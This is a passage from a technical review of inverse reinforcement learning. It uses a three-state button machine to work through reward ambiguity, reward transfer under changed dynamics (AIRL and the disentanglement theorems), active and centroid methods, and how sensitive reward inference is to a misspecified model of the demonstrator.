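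An agent eventually needs a single reward to act on, but Shehab, Tercan and Ozay observe that there is generally no consensus on how to choose one from the set. Linear programming chooses by margin, maximum entropy by likelihood, and AIRL often by requiring the reward to depend only on the state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay also mention a recent framework that chooses a reward for a particular application, possibly from outside the set.

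Another option is to choose the policy with the highest average return over the set of rewards. Because returns are linear in the reward, this is the best policy for the average reward. If all state-only rewards between −1 and 1 that satisfy the machine's two inequalities are equally likely, their average is (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5). A and B are tied again, so the average reward still gives no reason to prefer a or b.

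A learner can provide both a single reward and the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the set often has a short description. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the description is the policy and the formula that turns any V into a reward. For a hard-optimal one, it is a list of inequalities. The inequalities R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B) show that the data do not rank A against B, whereas the single reward (0, 0, 1) suggests that the two are equal.

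## Whether a learned reward works when the environment changes

In reward transfer, a learner infers a reward in one environment and an agent trains on it in another. Any remaining ambiguity about the reward is most harmful here, because two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the first environment can produce different behaviour in the second, where the same actions can have different effects.

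### How harmless shaping becomes harmful

A shaped reward learned by IRL may not transfer to new dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, but their theorem covers a bonus that depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Many IRL methods instead learn a reward for each state and action, which builds the training dynamics into the reward.

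*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with deterministic dynamics. Write T(s, a) for the state that action a leads to during training. A shaped reward over states and actions is

R̂(s, a) = R(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

Now suppose that in a new environment the same action leads to T'(s, a). Adding and subtracting γΦ(T'(s, a)) gives

R̂(s, a) = R(s) + [ γΦ(T'(s, a)) − Φ(s) ] + γ[ Φ(T(s, a)) − Φ(T'(s, a)) ]

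The first bracket is proper shaping in the new environment and doesn't change the best policy. The second adds a spurious bonus to every action that used to lead to a state with a higher potential than the one it leads to now.

The shaped table from the first section, with a potential of 4 in state C, shows why it matters whether rewards are attached to buttons or to moves. In that table, pressing c in A gives a reward of 2. Suppose an engineer swaps the destinations of buttons a and c. If the rewards stay attached to the buttons, an agent in A still gets 2 for every press of c, although c now leads back to A. It presses c forever, earning a discounted total of 4 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one. If the rewards are instead attached to moves, so that going from A to C gives 2 whichever button causes it, the best policy in A is to press a, which is also the best policy under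 the true reward.

A learned reward attached to moves can still fail when the discount factor changes. In the same table, staying in C gives 0 per step, staying in B gives 1, and moving from C to B gives −2. At the training discount factor of 0.5, moving to B yields a lower return than staying in C. At 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 10, so the agent moves from C to B, even though C is still the best state under the true reward.

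### Two tests on the three-state machine

We can test the rewards that the three families of methods learned for the machine under two changes. In the swap, button a leads to C and button c leads to A. In the closure, C is closed, so button c no longer works and the agent must choose between a and b. The table shows what a soft-optimal agent starting in A would do with each reward.

| Reward | Values | Chance of reaching C with each press after the swap | Chance of choosing B after the closure |
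|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 1, 2 for A, B, C | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Maximum entropy | −1, 0, 1 for A, B, C | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Linear program, larger penalty | 0, 0, 1 for A, B, C | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Linear program, smaller penalty | −1, −1, 1 for A, B, C | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Unrestricted AIRL | −1.68, −1.18, −0.68 for pressing a, b, c | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The unrestricted AIRL reward works badly after the swap. It gives the agent no reason to plan ahead, so the agent presses the buttons at the same rates as the demonstrator did before the swap, regardless of where they lead. Training on this reward therefore amounts to copying the demonstrator's policy. The agent's return from A is 0.68, less than the 1 it would get by pressing buttons at random.

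The formula for the spurious bonus explains the failure exactly. The potential here is the soft value function, which is 3.36 in A and 5.36 in C, so button c gets a bonus of 0.5 × (5.36 − 3.36) = 1 and button a gets a penalty of 1. Reaching C instead of A is really worth 1 after discounting, so the difference of 2 between the buttons turns a preference for C into an equally strong preference for A.

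This failure comes from the method's reward class, so a maximum-entropy learner with a separate reward for every state and button would have the same problem.

The tie between A and B after the closure has a different cause. A hard-optimal demonstrator always presses c, so no method could rank the other two states from its record without a prior belief. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, its press rates show that B ranks above A, but the linear program produces a tie because it keeps only the most frequent button in each state.

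Unrestricted AIRL passes the closure test because buttons a and b still lead where they did in training.

The swap test also assumes that the demonstrator cares about which state it reaches rather than which action it takes. The previous section showed that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for pressing a, b and c, wherever they lead, produce the same press rates. A demonstrator with those preferences would still press c half the time after the swap, as the unrestricted AIRL reward predicts. Every state-only reward in the table would then be wrong.

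### The disentanglement theorems

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if it gives the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set.

Their main theorem requires the training environment to be decomposable, which means that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The machine is decomposable because the agent can reach all three states in one step from A. The previous section's chessboard is not, because the agent changes colour with every move and so no chain connects the two colours.

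By the theorem, a state-only reward R' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if the true reward R is also state-only, the training environment is decomposable, and R' gives the same soft-optimal policy as R in that environment.

With deterministic dynamics, the proof is short. Two rewards that give the same policy have soft action values that differ only by some function of the state:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − f(s), and therefore V'(s) = V(s) − f(s)

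Writing out both action values, with s' for the next state, gives

R'(s) + γ( V(s') − f(s') ) = R(s) + γV(s') − f(s)

R'(s) − R(s) = γf(s') − f(s)

The left side does not depend on the action, so f must have the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. Linked states therefore have the same value of f, and in a decomposable environment f has a single value k in all states. Then R' equals R − (1 − γ)k everywhere, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

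The constant does matter if the agent can end the episode. Suppose we add an exit to the machine that gives zero reward from then on, and an agent is stuck in A. With rewards of (−1, 0, 1) it should leave, but with (0, 1, 2) it has no reason to. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that agents never stop.

The proof also has a gap when outcomes are random, a case the theorem is meant to cover. The equation then contains the average of f over the possible next states, and equal averages don't imply equal values. On the broken machine from the maximum-entropy section, every button leads to each state a third of the time. All its states are linked, but every state-only reward gives the same policy of pressing each button a third of the time. A learner could return (5, 0, 0), satisfy every condition of the theorem, and then send the agent to A once someone repaired the machine.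 The condition from Cao and colleagues in the previous section, that only constant functions have the same expected next value under all actions, works for random dynamics.

In a second theorem, Fu and colleagues prove the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Their proof uses an example much like the swap. From a starting state, action a leads to a good state and action b to a bad one, and the agent then returns to the start. Moving the rewards from the two states onto the two actions leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the two actions then switch destinations, the agent still takes action a, which now leads to the bad state.

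The example shows that a reward that depends on actions can fail, and a simpler argument extends this to all such rewards. If all actions have the same effect in an environment, they are equally good under a state-only true reward, so they must also be equally good under a disentangled reward. However, the theorem is wrong to exclude rewards that depend on the next state as well. The 1999 shaping theorem shows that R(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives the right policy under all dynamics for a fixed discount factor, even though it depends on the next state.

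The same reasoning supports AIRL's guarantee that its reward network g(s) learns the true reward plus a constant. This requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic and decomposable dynamics, and training that reaches its exact optimum. The definition of disentanglement does not cover rewards that are only approximately correct. Fu and colleagues mention that it could allow for some loss of return but leave this to future work, so the theorems do not bound the loss from a slightly wrong reward.

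### The original transfer experiments

The first experiment used randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. Any action taken in one state earned a reward of 1, and the agent started elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to an added constant, while AIRL with a state-action reward learned a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one from the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

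If those transition matrices made outcomes random, as seems likely, AIRL's guarantee doesn't cover the experiment. The experiment probably worked because comparing 4 actions in each of 16 states gives 48 equations for the 16 unknown values of f, and random transition matrices rarely allow any solution other than a constant.

In the second experiment, the agent was a point that had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go round the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

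The third experiment changed the agent's body instead of its surroundings. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs on the disabled ant.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 |
| State-action reward from the GAN version of guided cost learning | −44.8 |
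| State-only reward from the GAN version of guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. With the other methods, it did not move forward. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about the goal that a copied policy could not. But the ant scored only 41% of its score with the true reward, which does not fit the paper's claim of optimal or near-optimal behaviour.

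The comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence about shaping. The GAN version of guided cost learning had already failed on the undamaged ant, so shaping may not be the cause of its poor score here. It also used a small neural network for the reward, whereas AIRL used a linear function for g, and a reward may transfer better just because it is simpler.

Complex tasks often involve more than one reward, so *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL by dividing the policy into several skills, each with its own discriminator and state-only reward. The full reward then depends on which skill the agent is using, so AIRL's theorem would apply only if that skill counted as part of the state.

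### How often the conditions hold

Later researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's transfer results in some settings, and several blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) defend the method in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state. They claim that as the discount factor approaches 1, the learned reward transfers to all dynamics if and only if P − I has rank m − 1, where m is the number of states and P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy.

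This rank condition is easy to meet, since it fails only if the agent can end up in two or more separate regions that it never leaves. But it is too weak to guarantee transfer. The matrix P averages over the agent's actions, while the learner identifies a state-only reward by comparing actions with one another. On the broken machine, every entry of P is 1/3 and P − I has rank 2, so the condition holds even though the learner can infer nothing about the reward from the demonstrations.

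Zhang and colleagues ask how often the rank condition holds when the dynamics are unknown. They treat each row of P as a random draw in which all probability distributions over next states are equally likely. One singular value of P − I is zero, and as m grows, the others lie within about m^(−1/4) of 1. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches a given direction, so a second value near zero would mean that the rank condition almost failed. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result. When the researchers add maze-like barriers, the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

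Unlike most real environments, a matrix drawn this way lets the agent jump from any state to almost any other in one step. A robot or a point in a maze, for example, can move only to nearby states. In this respect, the random matrices are closer to the broken machine than to the environments in the experiments.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's failures come from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. Off-policy algorithms reuse data from earlier policies and have to reweight them, which adds variance. They argue that this variance degrades the learned reward, but that reusing data helps later, when an agent trains on a finished reward. They therefore recommend an on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for learning the reward, and an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), for training in the new environment.

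They tested all four combinations of the two algorithms, with five random seeds each, on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training on it with SAC did best overall, and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Both combinations that used SAC to learn the reward did poorly. These results don't depend on the rank theorem, and they suggest that weak optimisation may explain part of the original ant's shortfall.

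### Learning from several environments

If a learner can't assume that the reward depends only on the state, it needs demonstrations from more than one environment. Two environments can be enough when the learner knows both demonstrators' policies exactly, as shown in the previous section. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied how different the environments need to be. They assumed soft-optimal demonstrators and measured transfer by the return lost when an agent in a new environment follows a policy derived from the learned reward.

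*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits on transfer in terms of subspaces. Demonstrations from one environment determine the reward only in some directions and leave others, including potential shaping, undetermined. The learned reward transfers only to dynamics under which behaviour depends on sufficiently similar directions. Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments remove this restriction.

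The machine shows why "sufficiently" matters. Suppose a second machine works like the first, except that with probability ε a press of a leads to B, b to C and c to A. Two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same state-action reward, and each uses one of the machines. The learner finds the difference in value between A and B by dividing a difference between the demonstrators' log press rates by 0.5 × ε. An error of 0.02 in the log-rate difference becomes an error of 0.04 in the value difference if ε is 1, but an error of 4 if ε is 0.01, when the true value difference is only 1. The two machines still identify the reward in principle, but a learner with ordinary data would infer a reward with a large erroneous potential, which would produce spurious bonuses after a swap.

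Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's friction or mass but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature, and that the learner chooses from a finite set of environments.

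The algorithm cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the weights is reliable, then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest information gain. It measures information by the curvature of the soft value with respect to the weights. High curvature means that a small change in a weight would noticeably change the demonstrator's behaviour. Directions in weight space that only shape the reward have zero curvature. With only one unknown weight, the gain is the information from one more round in that environment divided by the information already collected.

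Villin and colleagues prove that the return lost in an environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a factor that depends on the amount of data in each round. If there is a single weight and every round is equally informative, the gain after n rounds is 1/n. In general, the worst loss across the set of environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, however many environments the set contains. If an environment's dynamics fall outside the set, there may be an additional error that more data can't remove.

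The loss shrinks as 1/n although errors in the weights shrink only as 1/√n, because a small error in a reward has a much smaller effect on the return of its best policy. On the three-state machine, a soft-optimal agent loses about 0.001 per press when R(B) is overestimated by 0.2, and roughly four times as much when it is overestimated by 0.4.

The initial cycle is less efficient than one would expect from this rate. Its guaranteed length grows with the number of environments, and the information it must collect grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration. Villin and colleagues report that a much shorter cycle worked well in practice. In their experiments, the active method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other imitation and IRL methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

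### Choosing a policy when the ambiguity remains

Researchers often cannot collect demonstrations in other environments and do not know what form the reward takes. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for a reasonable policy in this situation. They criticise methods that pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set as too optimistic, and methods that plan for the worst reward in the set as too cautious and hard to compute. Their method plans with the set's average reward, or centroid, which minimises the average loss.

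Averaging over rewards requires a weight for each one. The usual choice, equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies because more of those rewards make them optimal. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, and prove that every policy the demonstrator might have shown then gets the same total weight.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the average follows almost directly from the previous section's formula. Every reward in the feasible set is log π(a | s) plus terms that contain V, and those terms average to zero if each V(s) is equally likely to be anywhere between −C and C. The average, or centroid, is therefore log π(a | s), the same reward that unrestricted AIRL learns. An agent that plans with this reward after the swap always presses c, which keeps it in A.

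For a hard-optimal demonstrator, the centroid gives 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to all others in every visited state. In an unvisited state, it gives each of the k actions 1/k. On the machine, a demonstrator who starts in A and always presses c never visits B, so pressing any button in B has a reward of 1/3. After the closure, the agent moves to B because pressing a or b in A has a reward of 0. This choice happens to be right, but the agent would also move to B if it were a terrible place that the demonstrator had avoided.

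In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli also bound how many recordings the learner needs. If a hard-optimal demonstrator visits 50 states and each recording has at least a 10% chance of containing any given one, 70 recordings are enough to compute the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. The bound is much larger for a soft-optimal demonstrator, at roughly 370,000 recordings for an accuracy of 0.1 on the three-state machine with long recordings, although ordinary sampling error suggests that a few thousand would be enough.

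Their simulations used a 10 × 10 grid in which the four direction buttons worked normally for the demonstrator but in reverse for the learner. Under the centroid policies, the learner tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same states. This may be a sensible compromise between rewards that favour different policies, but it preserves actions more than goals. A learner with good reason to believe the reward depends only on the state would do better to use that assumption.

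### Errors that carry over into the new policy

Even a reward that transfers in principle has to be estimated from limited data, and the estimation errors carry over into the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. The learner has demonstrations from a soft-optimal demonstrator in a source environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from a target environment. The two environments may differ in dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

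Hao and colleagues leave the ambiguity for the user to resolve. They assume that the user knows the average reward of some chosen policy in every state, such as giving a patient no treatment. If the assumed reward is wrong, their method cannot correct it. On the three-state machine, the previous section's learner assumed that pressing a always gives a reward of 0 and inferred that the demonstrator liked pressing c. After the swap, an agent with that learned reward reaches C with only 19% of its presses.

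The obvious procedure, which Hao and colleagues call modular transfer, is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it. Its errors come from the estimated source dynamics, the estimated target dynamics, and any imbalance left in the source Bellman equation when fitting stops. Their coupled method solves the source and target equations together, which removes the direct effect of that imbalance.

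A single equation shows how this is possible. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.5q, whose solution is 2, but the fit stops at 1.8. The right side is then 1.9, which differs from the left side by 0.1. Dividing this difference by 1 − 0.5 gives 0.2, the amount by which the fit falls short. The difference is therefore enough to correct the error, and solving both sets of equations together makes the correction automatically. With many states, the division becomes a matrix inverse that depends on the source dynamics, so errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

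Both methods have finite-sample guarantees if the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough. The bound on squared value error has one term that shrinks as the inverse square root of the amount of source data and another that shrinks the same way with target data. The bound on lost return is proportional to the square root of the bound on squared value error, so it shrinks slowly. Hao and colleagues caution that the coupled method may not do better on every finite data set, since it solves a larger problem.

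They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using 25,000 episodes from the target environment and 2,500 from the source. The value errors below are squared errors averaged over all states.

| Target temperature | Value error, modular | Value error, coupled | Lost return, modular | Lost return, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
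| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduced the value error by about 90% but reduced the lost return by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on differences between the values of actions, so an error that raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change what the agent does. Coupling is therefore much more useful for predicting how well a treatment policy will perform than for finding the policy.

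A third method started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction to it. At the lowest temperature, its squared error in the reward was 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the modular method. But its value error was 6.42 and its lost return 0.168, about the same as the fully coupled method's.

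## What happens when the demonstrator is not as assumed

Misspecification occurs when the learner's assumed model of the demonstrator differs from how the demonstrator really behaves. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because no simple model captures how people turn preferences into actions. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, Joar Skalse expects psychology and machine learning to make these models more accurate, but never free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The practical concern is whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

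### One wrong press in a linear program

A linear program that treats every recorded press as optimal cannot allow for mistakes. On the three-state machine, one stray press of b forces the rewards of B and C to be equal, and adding a stray press of a leaves only constant rewards. If C closes and only buttons a and b work, a single mistake leaves only constant rewards.

Ratliff and colleagues (2006) added slack variables to maximum margin planning to allow for a suboptimal demonstrator. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the method as looking for a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms most other policies and falls behind the best of the rest by as little as possible.

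Suppose the machine's demonstrator starts in A and presses c 90% of the time and b 10% of the time. Its return is R(A) + 0.1 × R(B) + 0.9 × R(C), while the best policy earns R(A) plus the largest of the three rewards. Without slack, the two returns must be equal, so B and C must have the same reward. With a slack of 0.1, R(C) can exceed R(B) by up to 1, so the true reward (0, 1, 2) is allowed again. But R(B) can also exceed R(C) by up to 0.11, and constant rewards are allowed too, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing among the allowed rewards.

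A learner can also treat the recorded policy as a slightly perturbed copy of an optimal one. If it allows each press rate to be off by up to ten percentage points, "always press c" is a possible original, and the learner recovers Ng and Russell's conditions, R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B). This bound limits how often the demonstrator errs, whereas slack limits how much return it loses. If B had a reward of −100, the same 10% of slips would reduce the return by 10.2, which violates the slack constraint but still satisfies the perturbation bound.

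### A slip that looks like a preference

Maximum-entropy methods tolerate a demonstrator's mistakes only if mistakes that lose more reward are less frequent. Suppose the machine's rewards are 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. The demonstrator is soft-optimal except that button b is closer to c than a is, which raises b's log press rate by 0.5. The press rates for a, b and c are then 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, the same as for a soft-optimal demonstrator with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

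A maximum-entropy learner infers rewards of (0, 1, 2), which imply a preference for B over A that does not exist. The fit is perfect, so the error cannot be detected from the record. More data make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The estimated gap between B and A stays at 1, while its standard error falls from about 0.2 with 1,000 presses to 0.02 with 100,000.

Adversarial methods make the same error. AIRL with a state-only reward converges, at best, to (0, 1, 2) plus a constant, because its classifier is trained on the same presses. GAIL copies the demonstrator's slips and learns a policy that presses b 31% of the time.

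The linear program does best here if it keeps only the most frequent button in each state. It then returns (0, 0, 1), the true reward apart from its scale, because it discards the evidence that misled the other two methods. With the original demonstrator, who did prefer B to A, it discarded useful evidence in the same way.

An engineer can distinguish the two demonstrators by swapping the positions of a and b without changing their destinations. A demonstrator who prefers B will still press b 31% of the time. If position caused the difference, the rate for b will fall to 19%.

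### A wrong discount factor

The learner also needs the demonstrator's discount factor. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The log-odds of taking the immediate reward are then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is a probability of 62%.

An analyst knows that the immediate reward is 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To explain the same choices, the later reward x must satisfy 1 − 0.81x = 0.5, so x ≈ 0.62. The analyst therefore believes the demonstrator values the later reward less than the immediate one, although the demonstrator values it twice as much. If both became available at the same time, an assistant using the inferred rewards would choose the one the demonstrator values less.

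| Assumed discount factor | Inferred later reward | Preferred if both come at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 2.00 | Later reward |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | Later reward |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | Later reward, barely |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | Immediate reward |

AIRL makes the same error, because its shaping term includes the discount factor. The hard-optimal model does slightly better. A hard-optimal demonstrator always takes the immediate reward, which implies x ≤ 1.23 under the wrong discount factor. This bound excludes the true value of 2 but leaves open which reward is larger.

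Analysts can easily get the discount factor wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary fairly widely.

### Which errors each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) establishes exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. It treats a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes the function f, but the demonstrator follows g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that f maps to the same policy that g produced from the true reward.

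The learner's model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards are also equivalent, so the model works when it is correct.
3. The assumed model can produce every policy that the real one can, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
4. The two models differ for at least one reward.

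Two rewards are weakly equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the main results when the learner places no restriction on the reward.

| Error in the model | Hard-optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | Model has no temperature | Same order of policies | Same order of policies |
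| Other noise, but the best action stays the most frequent | No guarantee | Same optimal policies | No general guarantee |
| Wrong discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Wrong dynamics | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A wrong temperature does little harm because it only rescales the reward. A learner that assumes α = 1 when the demonstrator has α = 2 infers (0, 0.5, 1) instead of (0, 1, 2). The inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, although the change in scale would matter to someone comparing the reward with a price. This result assumes that the demonstrator has the same temperature in every state, so it does not cover one who is careful in some states and careless in others.

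The second row covers the mispressed-button example. The demonstrator pressed c most often and C was the best state, so the learner's best policy was correct even though it ranked B above A. The soft-optimal model has no similar general guarantee because a soft-optimal agent, like the traveller who prefers the direct train, doesn't always favour the action that is best for a perfect planner. In the machine example, the two models coincide.

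The hard-optimal model is not robust to any error. Skalse and Abate conclude that Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three models, followed by the soft-optimal model. Their comparison covers the models as stated. A linear program gains some of the Boltzmann model's robustness if noisy data are first reduced to the most frequent action in each state.

### How large the error can be

These results only classify rewards as equivalent or not, so a small error counts the same as a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between rewards. They first replace each reward R with the smallest-length reward that differs from R only by shaping, or by redistributing reward among possible next states without changing its average, and rescale it to a length of 1. The distance between two rewards is half the length of the difference between their rescaled versions. It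 is 0 if the rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate then replace "equivalent" with "at most ε apart" in the definition of robustness.

For state-only rewards on the machine, the calculation reduces to subtracting each reward's average and rescaling. The true reward (0, 1, 2) is a distance of 0.26 from (0, 0, 1), 0.5 from (1, 0, 2), which ranks A above B, and 1 from (2, 1, 0). The rewards (0, 0.99, 1) and (0.99, 0, 1) both make pressing c optimal but are 0.86 apart. So even when the hard-optimal model is correct, a learner that uses it has no useful bound on this distance.

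Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or dynamics rules out any guarantee of a reward distance below 0.5. By their definition, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart, although they describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A distance of 0.5 is still a very large error, equal to the distance between any informative reward and one that gives every policy the same return.

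It may seem odd that a minute error in the discount factor could do this, when an assumed factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5 merely changed the later reward from 2 to 1.39. The reason is that the theorem covers all rewards, including those with enormous shaping terms. Suppose the machine's true discount factor is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.51. The reward 0.98 × (0, 1, 2) explains the press rates, and so does the same reward with any shaping at the assumed factor:

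0.51 × Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [ 0.5 × Φ(s') − Φ(s) ] + 0.01 × Φ(s')

The bracketed term is shaping at the true discount factor, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The last term is a bonus for arriving in s'. If Φ is 300 in A and 0 elsewhere, every step that ends in A earns a bonus of 3, and an agent with the true discount factor stays in A forever.

Errors in the assumed dynamics can cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner's model assumes that pressing c always leads to C, but it actually leads to B 1% of the time. The model gives this outcome zero probability, so the outcome's reward could be −1,000 without affecting the fit. An agent that used this reward on the real machine would lose 10 per press of c on average and would avoid the button.

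Both counterexamples depend on rewards that a sensible learner might exclude. With state-only rewards on the machine, assuming 0.51 instead of 0.5 only shrinks the gaps by 2%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid the negative results if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Making rewards depend only on states and actions is not enough, because the learner can still add large shaping terms. Even with a state-only reward, a badly wrong discount factor can reverse a preference, as the analyst's did.

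Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any continuous behavioural model, a small change in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error. On the machine with rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, a soft-optimal demonstrator presses *a* 33.32% of the time, and reversing the rewards raises this to 33.35%. The two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, although the policies are almost the same. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make any reward large without affecting behaviour. But in this example, if the learner reports standard errors, they would show that it can't rank the states.

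### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the data identify the reward parameters θ and that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount c > 0. Then, averaged over data sets,

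squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real and assumed policies

where the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits and both policies use the true reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the bound applies, improving the human model reliably tightens the limit on the reward error.

We can test the bound on the example of the mispressed button. Suppose the learner knows that R(A) = 0, R(C) = 2 and R(B) is between 0 and 1, and has to estimate R(B). Under the true reward, the assumed model predicts press rates of 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576, and the divergence from the actual rates is 0.025. The smallest curvature over this range is 0.042, so the bound on the squared error is 1.19. The actual squared error is 1, so the bound is nearly tight, but even a divergence of 0.025 allows an error as large as the whole range.

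Hong and colleagues also prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, for any record of behaviour there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof adds a narrow spike to the demonstrator's action distribution at each recorded angle. The spikes contain so little probability that the demonstrator's policy stays close to the assumed one, but they make the recorded angles the most likely ones. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, and their concavity assumption rules it out.

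Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a unique reward, that strong concavity is hard to interpret, and that squared distance is a poor measure of error. Doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its opposite are close together. The two groups' theorems are compatible because shaping the reward does not change the policy, so the curvature along the shaping direction is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply. A user who has restricted the reward enough to identify it can use the bound, but has to check that c is not too small.

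Hong and colleagues simulated several demonstrator biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small errors in the model of the human did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. The same was true for a bias they derived from real players' demonstrations.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how the demonstrator is irrational with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality, on random MDPs and in a driving environment. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid world, a demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for it to consider. A Boltzmann learner concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. The paper also finds that a known irrationality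 sometimes makes the reward easier to infer. Errors can also be informative on the machine, where a demonstrator who never errs reveals nothing about A and B.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

A learner may not know how its demonstrators err but may have some idea of how much return they lose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build on this. For each demonstrator k with occupancy measure ρ_k, the user declares an upper limit ε_k on the lost return. The learner keeps every reward for which some list of values V satisfies Junca and Leiva's inequalities, so that no action in state s is worth more than V(s), and also

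Σ d₀(s) V(s) − Σ ρ_k(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

With one demonstrator and ε = 0, these are the usual conditions for optimality. All the constraints are linear, and each new demonstrator adds one more, so the set of rewards can only shrink. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 so that the limits have a definite meaning.

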